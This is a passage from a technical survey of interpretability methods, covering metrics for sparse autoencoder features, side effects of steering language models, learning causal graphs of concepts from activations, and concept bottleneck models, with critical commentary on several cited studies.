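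Joshi and colleagues also found that MCC can be high even for pure noise, because the best match among thousands of features will correlate with a concept by chance. A random code with half as many dimensions as there were examples scored 0.83. Choosing the features on one set of sentences and scoring them on another, as the multi-concept team did, removes most of this inflation.

MCC can also understate how well features capture a concept, because it counts only one feature per concept. If a concept is the sum of ten uncorrelated features with equal variance, each feature's correlation with the concept is only 1/√10, or about 0.32, even though the ten together determine it exactly.

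Probes had the highest MCC up to a correlation of 0.9, though their scores began to fall above 0.5. Among the SAEs trained on the generated sentences, the Top-K SAE did best. The team repeated the experiment with the past tense and the passive voice as the correlated pair. Probes again led by a wide margin, but their scores dropped sharply from a correlation of 0.9. SAEs trained on ordinary text recovered the past tense much better than those trained on the generated sentences, especially in Gemma-2-2B.

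### Disentanglement and completeness

The second set of measures comes from Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*. A researcher trains a probe to predict each of K concepts from L features, and records how much each feature contributes in a table R, whose columns each add up to 1. In this invented table, two features serve sentiment and two serve tense:

| | Sentiment | Tense |
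|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

Disentanglement measures whether each feature serves a single concept. For feature i it is

D_i = 1 + Σ_k P_ik log_K P_ik,

where P_ik is the entry R_ik divided by the total of row i. Here D is 1 for every feature, the best possible score. Completeness measures whether each concept relies on a single feature:

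C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_L R_ij.

This is only 0.5 for both concepts, because each depends on two of the four features.

Informativeness is the accuracy with which a probe can predict the concepts from all the features. Explicitness measures how simple that probe can be. A researcher trains probes of increasing capacity, plots their error against capacity, and computes

E = 1 − A/A₀.

Here A is the area between the curve and the lowest error reached, and A₀ is what that area would be if the error fell in a straight line from a baseline guess to the best possible value. E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other.

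None of these scores is enough on its own. If every feature is an equal mixture of all the concepts, a linear probe can still recover each concept perfectly, so informativeness and explicitness are both 1 while disentanglement is 0. Conversely, Joshi and colleagues built a code that omitted nine of ten concepts and still got a perfect disentanglement score, because its only feature encoded a single concept.

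In the multi-concept study, most SAE features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. The team confirmed this by training probes limited to k features. With about ten features, probes on most kinds of SAE came close to the accuracy of a probe on the whole activation. Probes on the ReLU SAE were still improving at 10 to 50 features. The ReLU SAE was also barely sparse, with 40–50% of its features active at once, compared with about 2% or less for the Top-K SAE.

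Completeness can understate how widely a concept is spread across the features of a large SAE. A concept divided evenly among ten of 5,000 features scores 1 − log 10/log 5,000 = 0.73, but steering one of those features would act on only a tenth of the concept's representation.

### Why the probes do well despite the proof

The success of the probes can be consistent with Kumar and colleagues' proof that a probe can put weight on a correlated concept. The proof establishes only that this weight is not zero, and the multi-concept study's measures are not very sensitive to it.

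Suppose that two uncorrelated concepts a and b each take the value 1 or −1, and that a probe for a computes the score a + 0.5b. The score is always positive when a is 1 and negative when a is −1, so the probe is 100% accurate on a. It is 50% accurate on b, the same as if it ignored b. Its correlation with a is 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89, compared with more than 0.99 if b's weight were 0.1. But steering along the weights of a + 0.5b would push b half as far as a.

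The decline at high correlations also fits the proof. If two labels are each true half the time, a correlation of 0.5 means they disagree in 25% of the training examples. At 0.9 they disagree in 5%, which leaves few examples that penalise the wrong feature. At 1 the labels are identical, so no training method could tell the concepts apart.

### Independence, selectivity and disjointness

To see what happens when a concept changes, the team chose one SAE feature for each concept value and set it to five times its largest value in the training data. They added back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild. With a linear decoder, this is the same as steering along a fixed direction:

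h′ = h + (5m_i − f_i)d_i,

where f_i is the feature's current value, m_i its largest value in training and d_i its decoder direction. Probes trained on the last layer then estimated the probability of each concept value.

Let Δ_ij be the change in the log-probability of value j after steering the feature for value i. The team defined two scores:

- Selectivity = |Δ_ii| / Σ_j |Δ_ij|, which is high if the feature changes its own value more than it changes others.
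- Independence = |Δ_ii| / Σ_j |Δ_ji|, which is high if a value responds to its own feature more than to those of others.

The sums exclude i and other values of the same concept, since making a sentence more positive must make it less negative. Both scores can exceed 1.

The team also tested whether features were disjoint, which they defined as additivity. Steering two features together should change each concept by the sum of their separate effects:

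Δ_k(i and j) = Δ_k(i) + Δ_k(j).

For this test they used log-odds, which are more likely to add up when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A small invented table, with one unit for all the effects, shows how features can be additive without being selective:

| Steering towards | Effect on positive | Effect on past | Effect on passive | Selectivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
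| Past | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Passive | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Positive and past together | 3 | 7 | 2 | – | – |

The last row is the sum of the first two, so these features are additive. But steering towards positive sentiment changes the tense more than the sentiment.

The trained SAEs behaved in much this way. The table gives mean scores, with the best score for any concept value in brackets. R² measures how well the sum of two separate effects predicted the effect of steering both features, for science and for positive sentiment:

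| Model, SAE and training correlation | Independence | Selectivity | R² (science, positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, ReLU, 0.1 | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.30 (0.89) | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Pythia-70M, ReLU, 0.9 | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.30 (0.89) | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Pythia-70M, Top-K, 0.1 | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.27 (0.74) | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Pythia-70M, Top-K, 0.9 | 0.36 (1.00) | 0.30 (0.61) | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Pythia-70M, SSAE, 0.1 | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.33 (0.85) | 1.00, 1.00 |
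| Pythia-70M, SSAE, 0.9 | 0.42 (1.41) | 0.62 (2.74) | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU, 0.1 | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.93, 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU, 0.9 | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.94, 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Top-K, 0.1 | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.99, 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Top-K, 0.9 | 0.33 (0.76) | 0.32 (1.01) | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SSAE, 0.1 | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.30 (0.75) | 1.00, 1.00 |
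| Gemma-2-2B, SSAE, 0.9 | 0.21 (0.51) | 0.25 (0.98) | 1.00, 1.00 |

Steering usually raised the target value, but it also changed many unrelated ones. A selectivity of 0.30 means that the other values together changed about 3.3 times as much as the target. Each sum covers seven to nine other values, so on average each changed a little under half as much as the target. If steering had changed every value equally, selectivity would have been 0.11–0.14.

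The scores somewhat overstate how many concepts are affected. A single unwanted shift towards science also lowers the probabilities of the other three domains, so it adds four terms to the sum.

The team chose the features behind these figures by estimating how much each contributed to a probe's prediction. In another version of the analysis, they chose the features whose activations correlated best with each concept. Selectivity on Pythia-70M at a correlation of 0.1 was then 0.29 for the ReLU SAE and 0.84 for the Top-K SAE, with R² values of 0.98 to 1.00. The choice of feature can therefore matter a lot, though even at a selectivity of 0.84 the unwanted changes add up to more than the intended one.

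Raising the correlation in the SAEs' training data from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference to most scores, and selectivity rose for the SSAE on Pythia-70M. Correlated SAE training data is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the spillover. The language models had already learned from ordinary text, so any associations they learned from it were present at every correlation level.

### What additivity can establish

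The team concluded from the high R² values that each feature operates on its own subspace, but additive effects don't show that the features are separate. If the final probe scores respond linearly to changes in the steered activation, the effects of any two directions add up, even if the directions are identical. An R² near 1 therefore shows only that the response was close to linear.

A nearly linear response is not very surprising, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activation it receives. A vector added in the middle layer is therefore carried forward to the last one, where the probes can read it directly. The SSAE was trained on the last layer. If the team also steered at that layer, the perfect R² values are mathematically guaranteed, because the probes' scores are weighted sums of the same activation.

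Additivity is still useful because a researcher who has measured each feature's side effects can add them to predict those of a combination of features. The team is also right to warn that directions that do not overlap can still have overlapping effects. Later layers may combine the two directions, or a probe may respond to both.

### How far the spillover results extend

The generated sentences are much less varied than ordinary text and cover only four concepts. The steering was also very strong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests that stronger steering causes more unintended changes to other features and is more likely to move the activation outside its normal range. The multi-concept team varied the strength for science and positive sentiment. In Gemma-2-2B, steering one often had little effect on the other, so the averages do not apply to every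 pair.

It is also unclear how much of the spillover comes from the last-layer probes. They were accurate on their own concepts and at chance on the others, which the team took as evidence that the probes did not cause it. But the probe that computes a + 0.5b would pass the same test. A probe may also give unpredictable outputs on activations far from those it was trained on. Measuring the concepts in the model's generated text would avoid both problems, but the team gives only a few examples of such text and no scores. When steered towards science with an SAE trained on uncorrelated sentences, Gemma-2-2B continued a story with a girl who had a rare genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on perfectly correlated sentences, the girl had a heart condition and was also "brave".

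The steering scores cover only SAE features, so they do not show whether the directions of the more accurate probes would have been more selective. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, suggests they might not have been, because it found that how well a direction detected its concept did not predict how entangled it was with other concepts or how much collateral damage it caused. SAE-based methods combined good detection with little damage on complex datasets, but simpler methods did better on simple datasets.

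### Features that detect and features that control

Spillover could also arise because researchers choose features by what activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 words it most promotes, and then computed two scores:

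- The input score is the share of the words that most strongly activate the feature that are also among those 20.
- The output score is the rise in the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 words, weighted by its rank, when the feature is amplified on a neutral prompt such as "In my experience,".

Researchers scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored high on both. For example, a layer 8 feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it had no useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school" over and over. Amplifying a layer 22 feature with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write coherently about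 hair.

Features in the middle layers usually scored low on both measures. Most of the features in the multi-concept study came from a middle layer, so poor control in that study is not surprising.

Removing features with low output scores improved steering. At a threshold of 0.9, the number of promoted words in each generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This test is partly circular, because the output score depends on the same 20 words. On AxBench, a separate benchmark that also scores fluency and whether the model follows its instructions, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over published results for SAEs. Part of that improvement came from differences in test setup. In their own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

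Choosing features one by one may also be too simple. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that some low-ranked features are worth including because their directions resemble those of useful features, while others counteract the highly ranked ones.

The gap between detection and control also occurs without SAEs. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the difference between average activations perfectly separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones, but steering with that difference made the language model refuse less often and fabricate more. A hand-picked direction reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals on 50 questions about real entities.

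Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain such failures by splitting a direction's effect into three factors. Let r be 1 for each word that expresses the concept and 0 for every other word, and let p be the model's probabilities for the next word. Steering by a small vector v changes the words' scores by Jv, where J describes how the later layers respond to small changes. The total probability of the concept's words then changes by approximately

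σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv),

where σ_p and Corr_p are the standard deviation and correlation over words, weighted by p.

The first factor, capacity, is large if the later layers respond to the direction at all. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is P, this factor equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and about 0.1 when P is 0.01. The third, alignment, is positive if steering favors the concept's words over others and negative if it suppresses them.

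Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. The later layers responded mainly to a few dozen directions, about 1% of the dimensions, and these directions varied with the context. Linear probes had only 38% more capacity than random directions. Restricting the probes to the responsive directions raised the median steering effect by 17–118%, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%.

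Steering can have a stronger effect without being more selective. For a given context and steering vector, capacity is the same for every concept, so increasing it alone would magnify the intended change and the side effects by the same proportion. Responsiveness depends on the context, not the vector, so to make a direction more selective, a researcher would have to improve its alignment with the target concept relative to the other concepts.

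## Can a graph of concept dependencies be learned from a trained network?

Steering experiments measure how much changing one concept changes the others. Structure learning aims for a similar result, a directed graph of which concepts depend on which, but fits the graph to recorded activations without intervening. A learned graph could also suggest a high-level model for causal abstraction, where a researcher has to write the model before testing it.

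### Fitting a graph to activations

The researcher runs N inputs through the network, records the values of M concepts for each, and stores them in a table C with N rows and M columns. The values may be probe scores or SAE features. A common method then predicts each column as a weighted sum of the others, C ≈ CW, where W_ij is the weight of the arrow from concept i to concept j. Training minimises

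‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W).

The first term is the prediction error, the second pushes weak arrows to zero, and h(W) penalises cycles. Without h(W), the graph would have arrows in both directions between two correlated concepts, because each helps to predict the other.

Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, propose the penalty

h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + M log s,

where W∘W is W with every entry squared, I is the identity matrix, and s is larger than the absolute value of every eigenvalue of W∘W. If the graph has no cycles, we can list causes before effects, which puts all the nonzero entries of W∘W above the diagonal. The determinant is then sᴹ and the penalty is 0. Any cycle makes the penalty positive. For two concepts with s = 1 and weights a and b on the two opposite arrows, it equals −log(1 − a²b²). This is 0.53 if both weights are 0.8, and 0 if either arrow is missing. In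 general, the penalty shrinks an arrow only if the arrow lies on a cycle.

The penalty therefore forces the fit to drop one of the two arrows, but it applies equally to both, so it doesn't determine which one.

### Why correlations don't give the direction

Take two yes-no concepts A and B with the correlated table from earlier: both true in .45 of cases, only A true in .05, only B true in .05, and neither in .45. Suppose that A causes B. A is true half the time, and B is true with probability .9 if A is true and .1 if it is not. This gives .5 × .9 = .45 for both true, and the other three entries also match. Now suppose that B causes A with the same probabilities. The table is identical, because swapping the names A and B doesn't change it. A hidden common cause can produce it too, like the source of the text in the earlier example. The three models differ only under intervention:

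| Model | Probability of B after setting A to true | Probability of A after setting B to true |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B | .9 | .5 |
| B causes A | .5 | .9 |
| Common cause only | .5 | .5 |

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a general limit on learning from observations. If two models fit the observations but disagree about some share of interventions, a method that uses only observations must get at least half that share wrong, on average, for one of the two models. The researchers also trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of colored digits in which ink hue was correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. But when the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, which was also how often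 hue-based labels differed from shape-based ones.

Interventions can settle such questions. Khanzadeh and colleagues start with a set of candidate models, repeatedly choose an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, and discard those whose predictions are wrong. This took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The method's guarantee holds only if the true model is among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, some guarantees were false, and twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of the false ones.

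Assumptions can also settle the direction. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) lists several sets of assumptions that earlier researchers proved sufficient. One set is linear effects, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. Another is linear effects and Gaussian noise with equal or known variance for every variable. With three or more variables, patterns of independence can rule out some graphs, but often more than one remains. No assumption that treats A and B alike can settle the direction for the table above, because the table is symmetric. Knowing that the network computes A in an earlier layer than B would at least rule out an arrow from B to A.

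A least-squares fit may nevertheless return a definite direction only because of the units chosen for the variables. If "true" is coded as 1 and "false" as −1, A and B each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. A graph with an arrow from A to B leaves all of A's variance and 36% of B's unexplained, for a total error of 1.36. The reverse arrow gives the same total. Doubling the numbers used for A raises its variance to 4. The errors become 4 + 0.36 = 4.36 for A causing B and 1 + 1.44 = 2.44 for B causing A, so the second graph now has the lower error. The scale of an SAE feature is also partly arbitrary, since doubling its value and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstructed activation the same.

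In simulated data, variance usually rises from cause to effect. Reisach and colleagues found that this pattern explains much of the apparent success of two leading methods for learning causal graphs from such data. Sorting the variables by increasing variance and then choosing each one's causes from those before it worked about as well. When the researchers gave all the variables equal variance, the two methods no longer recovered the true graphs.

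### A graph of the dataset or of the network

Even a correct causal graph might describe how concepts are related in the texts rather than how the network computes them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that concepts co-occurring in data tend to be active together inside networks. A fitted graph can therefore contain an arrow between two features even if no layer uses either to compute the other.

Features from the same layer cannot cause one another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a simple network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two layers and Y is the output. Each number in H₂ depends on H₁ but not on the other numbers in H₂. Two features of H₂ may be strongly correlated, but only because both depend on H₁ and ultimately on the input. An arrow between them in a learned graph can at most summarise that shared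 dependence.

Methods that vary the input instead of overwriting activations have a similar problem. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) studies small networks that decide which quadrant of the plane a point lies in. Its method shifts the input until a chosen group of neurons stops activating, then draws an arrow from the group to each neuron whose activation changed significantly. In a hand-built network, the strongest arrows ran in both directions between first-layer neurons and a later neuron that depended on them. Because the later neuron cannot affect the earlier ones, these arrows show which neurons change together as the input shifts, rather than which neurons depend on which.

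Bleher also applied the method to untrained networks, a check that should be made for any learned graph. The trained networks gave much larger structures than the hand-built ones, with up to 365 connected groups of neurons against at most 23. But networks with random weights gave structures comparable in size to those of the trained networks. For one architecture, five of the twelve random structures were larger than the trained network's structure for the same quadrant, so a large or intricate graph is not evidence that training created it.

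### Causal Concept Graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) fitted graphs to the activations of GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 355 million parameters. They used 300 questions each from the reasoning datasets ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. They averaged each question's layer 12 activations over all tokens, then trained an SAE on the averages. The SAE had 256 features, of which exactly 13 were active per question. The 64 most frequently active features became the nodes of the graph. The fitted graphs had 226 to 260 arrows, or about 6% of the entries in W.

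They attribute their cycle penalty to DAGMA, but the formula they print, tr(e^(W∘W)) − M, is an older penalty that Bello and colleagues credit to Zheng and colleagues (2018). Both penalties are zero only for graphs without cycles, so the mix-up matters little here.

To evaluate the graphs, they introduced the Causal Fidelity Score (CFS). For each feature i, they set its value to 0 in the table C, recompute the predictions CW, and let Δᵢ be the average change over the features that i has arrows to. They then pair 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones:

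CFS = (1/20) Σ min(Δ_chosen / max(Δ_random, 0.001), 10).

A score of 1 means that the chosen features have no more effect than random ones. The alternatives choose features in other ways:

| How the features were chosen | Mean CFS |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows in the learned graph | 5.65 |
| Largest variance | 3.38 |
| Largest activation | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

Meherab and colleagues describe the variance ranking as an adaptation of ROME, an established method for locating facts in language models, but the ranking leaves out ROME's interventions on the network.

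They interpret the result as evidence that the graph identifies features with large causal influence. But they calculate the score without running GPT-2 again. Column j of CW is the sum of cᵢW_ij over all i, so setting cᵢ to 0 changes it by cᵢW_ij. Δᵢ is therefore the feature's total activation multiplied by the average weight of its outgoing arrows. The score shows that features with many arrows in the fitted graph have large effects according to that same graph.

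Features without outgoing arrows raise the score further. Their Δ is 0, so any pair in which the random feature has no outgoing arrows and the chosen one has a noticeable effect counts as 10. If 52% of the random features had no outgoing arrows and the others had the same effect as the chosen ones, the score would be 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 1 = 5.68. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many pairs reach the cap for this reason, and suggest sampling only random features that have outgoing arrows, which would lower the score in this example to 1.

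The random baseline is also odd, because its mean (1.032) and standard deviation (0.034) are the same for all three datasets, although the graphs differ. Such a small standard deviation is also hard to reconcile with a formula in which many pairs reach the cap, since a single pair at the cap contributes 0.5 to an average over 20 pairs.

The score does not measure whether individual arrows are right. If we reversed every arrow, different features would have the most outgoing arrows, and those features could score just as well. Checking an arrow would require intervening on GPT-2 itself, as in the earlier test of an edge between two concepts. There is also reason to doubt that the LogiQA graph is more chain-like because LogiQA questions require sequential deduction. The LogiQA prompts had close to zero words by the researchers' own count, because the dataset stores its passages in a separate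 field. If GPT-2 received those prompts, we can learn little about deduction from the graph.

### Learning the features and the graph together

Structure learning is easier to judge when the true graph is known. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 24 features, eight each with zero, one and two parents. A feature could be active only when all its parents were. Their method trains an SAE and a graph in alternation and compares whole sets of parents instead of adding arrows one by one. It recovered all 24 parent sets and rejected all 32 false ones designed to look plausible, for example because the features were correlated. An ordinary SAE also found all 24 features, so finding the right features does not guarantee the right graph.

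An arrow here means that one feature is a more specific version of another, as "golden retriever" is of "dog". It does not mean that the network computes one from the other. The artificial data also follow the rule the method assumes. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, where the true graph is unknown, 70% of sampled relations passed three checks: the relation held on new text, the more specific feature added information beyond its parents, and a language model rated the relation as sensible. For a graph fitted afterwards to an ordinary SAE, 41% passed.

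Co-activation can mislead even for relations of this kind. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, require that the general feature be active whenever the specific one is. SAEs trained on visual data often violated this requirement through absorption, in which a specific feature takes the place of the general one and keeps it from activating. A "tennis racket" feature might then be active while "tennis" is not, so a graph based on co-activation could miss the relation.

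### Counterfactuals written by the model

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, build graphs from a language model's answers about texts, without reading its activations. They tested Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-OSS-20b on 1,448 synthetic patient descriptions, 2,096 film reviews and 395 pairs of answers to compare. The method has four phases:

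1. The model classifies each text, for instance as describing migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as fever, and reports which classes each concept supports in each text.
3. It rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time, in chains of 11 steps. A rewrite counts if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. The model gets up to five further attempts.
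4. An algorithm called σ-CG, which allows cycles, fits a graph to the concept values and the model's classifications. The classification can have only incoming arrows.

The rewrites add combinations that are rare in the original data. In the science and fantasy collection, they could supply many more negative texts about science, so the correlation in the data would influence the graph less. *Causal Concept Graphs* has no such safeguard.

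To evaluate a graph, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues predicted each variable from its parents and compared the accuracy with that of other sets of concepts. For the model's classifications, the parents were 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the average alternative:

| Model | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 67% vs 61% | 80% vs 77% | 79% vs 74% |
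| gpt-OSS-20b | 67% vs 59% | 84% vs 78% | 83% vs 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% vs 56% | 80% vs 75% | 64% vs 62% |

The parents' advantage for the concepts themselves was 1 to 11 points. This is evidence that the parents are informative, although the comparison excluded every set that contained all of them. It does not indicate the direction of the dependencies, since correlated concepts can predict each other equally well.

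The researchers knew which concept each rewrite was meant to change, which could have provided better evidence of direction. But as they describe it, σ-CG treats all the texts as one dataset, so it does not seem to use this information. The limit on side effects may also hide real dependencies, because if changing one concept normally changes three others, the method would reject the rewrites that show it.

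The graphs for Gemini and Qwen stopped changing as the chains grew longer, while small differences remained for gpt-OSS. Stable graphs could still contain a consistent error, and the same model proposes the concepts, labels them, rewrites the texts and judges the rewrites. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the model's reports may not be faithful to how it reaches its answers. They also tested only the immediate parents, not longer chains of influence.

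### Probing for the variables behind the text

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, start from a known causal graph and ask whether a language model represents the graph's hidden variables. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on a million short programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each example gave the starting grid, the final grid and the program, but not the intermediate states, which are the hidden variables. They then trained probes to read, after each action, the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock.

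If the activations merely record the actions, a probe might still succeed by learning to run the program itself. To control for this, Jin and Rinard trained a second probe on the same activations, but with labels from a world where "turn right" means turn left, "turn left" means move, and "move" means turn right. A probe that did all the computation itself should learn both versions equally well, so a higher score on the original version is evidence that the model did some of the computation.

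Let acc(M, M′) be the accuracy when the language model learned from world M and the probe's labels come from world M′. The model's contribution is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M),

but measuring it would require training a second language model on M′. Jin and Rinard prove that acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), which requires only a second probe, is no larger than this contribution if acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M). They argue that the condition holds here because the two worlds differ only in what the actions are called.

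They applied the test separately to two groups of states. Training programs had six to ten actions, so the model had seen states 6 to 10 as final grids, but never states 1 to 5 or 11 to 15. These are the approximate results for the most flexible probe, a network with two hidden layers:

| States | Original labels | Altered labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 51% | 36% | 15 points |
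| 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 | 58% | 51% | 7 points |

The model would seem to represent the unseen states better if judged by accuracy alone, but the evidence that it contributed is stronger for the other states. The difference was positive for both groups and all three types of probe, including a linear one.

The result depends on which altered world is used. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the differences were scattered around zero. They attribute this to the labels being too similar, since the swap usually just produces a mirror image of the robot's path. A null result with one altered world therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the hidden variables.

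This control is stricter than random labels because a probe cannot work out random labels from the actions. But it requires knowing how the text was generated and how it would change under different rules. Jin and Rinard note that the alternative is hard to define for a property such as part of speech. Their experiment also does not test whether the transformer computes each state from the previous one, as in the graph behind the data.

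## What changes when a network is built to predict concepts jointly?

A graph fitted to a trained network may not match anything the network computes. Concept bottleneck models (CBMs), proposed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020), avoid this problem by making the concepts part of the computation.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. A concept predictor maps an input x, such as a photograph of a bird, to yes-or-no concepts c, such as "yellow crown". A label predictor then maps the concepts to a label y, here the species, without access to x. Someone who notices a wrong concept can correct it, and the label predictor recomputes the species. In an ordinary network, correcting a probe's output would change nothing, because no later layer takes it as input.

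Standard CBMs predict each concept separately:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x) · … · p(c_C | x).

In a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM), correcting one concept leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a yellow warbler, which is yellow all over. If a user corrects the bird's primary color to yellow, that is also evidence that its crown is yellow, but a standard CBM does not update the probability of a yellow crown.

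Researchers call such a correction an intervention, but it is more like an observation, because the user tells the model something about the input without changing the input. In the collection where topic and sentiment agree in 90% of texts, correcting the topic to "science" should raise the probability of positive sentiment from .5 to .9, if the text gives no other clue. A standard CBM leaves the probability at .5.

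### Spreading a correction

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, predict the concepts in a fixed order, each from the input and the concepts before it:

p(c | x) = Πₖ p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

A correction to one concept directly changes the predictions for later concepts, but updating earlier ones requires weighted sampling. Suppose the model predicts sentiment before topic, half of its sampled sentiments are positive, and the user corrects the topic to science. The model gives "science" a probability of .9 after a positive sample and .1 after a negative one. When the samples are weighted by these probabilities, the positive ones make up .9 of the total weight. In tests by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, this kind of model took about 15 times as long to make predictions as a standard concept bottleneck model.

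Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, train networks that compute an energy, a number that is lower when the input, concepts and label fit together better:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y).

The first energy term compares the input with the label, the second compares it with each concept separately, and the third relates the concepts to one another and to the label. The model searches for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. After a correction, it keeps the corrected value fixed and infers the rest again.

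Vandenhirtz and colleagues model the concepts' logits, the numbers that the sigmoid function turns into probabilities. They give the logits a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ(x) and covariance Σ(x), or a single Σ for all inputs. If a correction sets the first logit to η₁′, the expected second logit becomes

μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁)(η₁′ − μ₁).

Suppose the logits for two concepts each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Setting the first logit to 2 raises the second logit's mean to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and lowers its variance from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The probability of the second concept rises from .5 to about .82. A model that predicts the concepts separately leaves the second logit at 0 and the probability at .5.

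But the user has said only that the first concept is present, not that its logit is 2. Vandenhirtz and colleagues pick the logit that makes the corrected concept most probable within a 99% confidence region, which here would be 2.58. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, objects that the model then conditions on an assumed logit rather than on the concept itself. The difference can be large. In this example, Bayes' rule would raise the second concept's probability only to about .57, because when logits are this close to 0, whether each concept is present is mostly random.

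Park instead uses K latent classes, which are unlabelled types of input, each with its own typical concepts. Within a class, the concepts are independent:

p(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) Πⱼ p(cⱼ | k, x),

where πₖ(x) is the weight of class k. A correction multiplies each class's weight by the probability that the class gives to the true value, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. The science magazine and the fantasy forum from the earlier example are two such classes. Correcting the topic to science raises the magazine's weight from .5 to .947, so the probability of positive sentiment becomes .947² + .053² ≈ .9. The update is exact and requires no sampling or search.

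Some concepts entail others, and a model can use these entailments directly. In an example from *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), correcting "electrical equipment" in a photograph also corrected "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment". Together, the three corrections changed the label from "server room" to the correct "locker room", while correcting "electrical equipment" alone did not.

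### Causal graphs inside the model

Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, build a directed graph of concepts into the network. The network first makes a preliminary prediction of every concept, then predicts each one again from the preliminary values of its parents and from features of the input. Setting a concept's value works like an intervention in any structural causal model.

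A correction therefore travels only in the direction of the arrows. In the graph

smoking → bronchitis → shortness of breath,

correcting bronchitis changes shortness of breath but not smoking. This is the right answer if a doctor asks what would happen if the bronchitis were cured. But a doctor who corrects a missed diagnosis has also learned that the patient is more likely to smoke. The Gaussian and latent-class models can update both of the other concepts.

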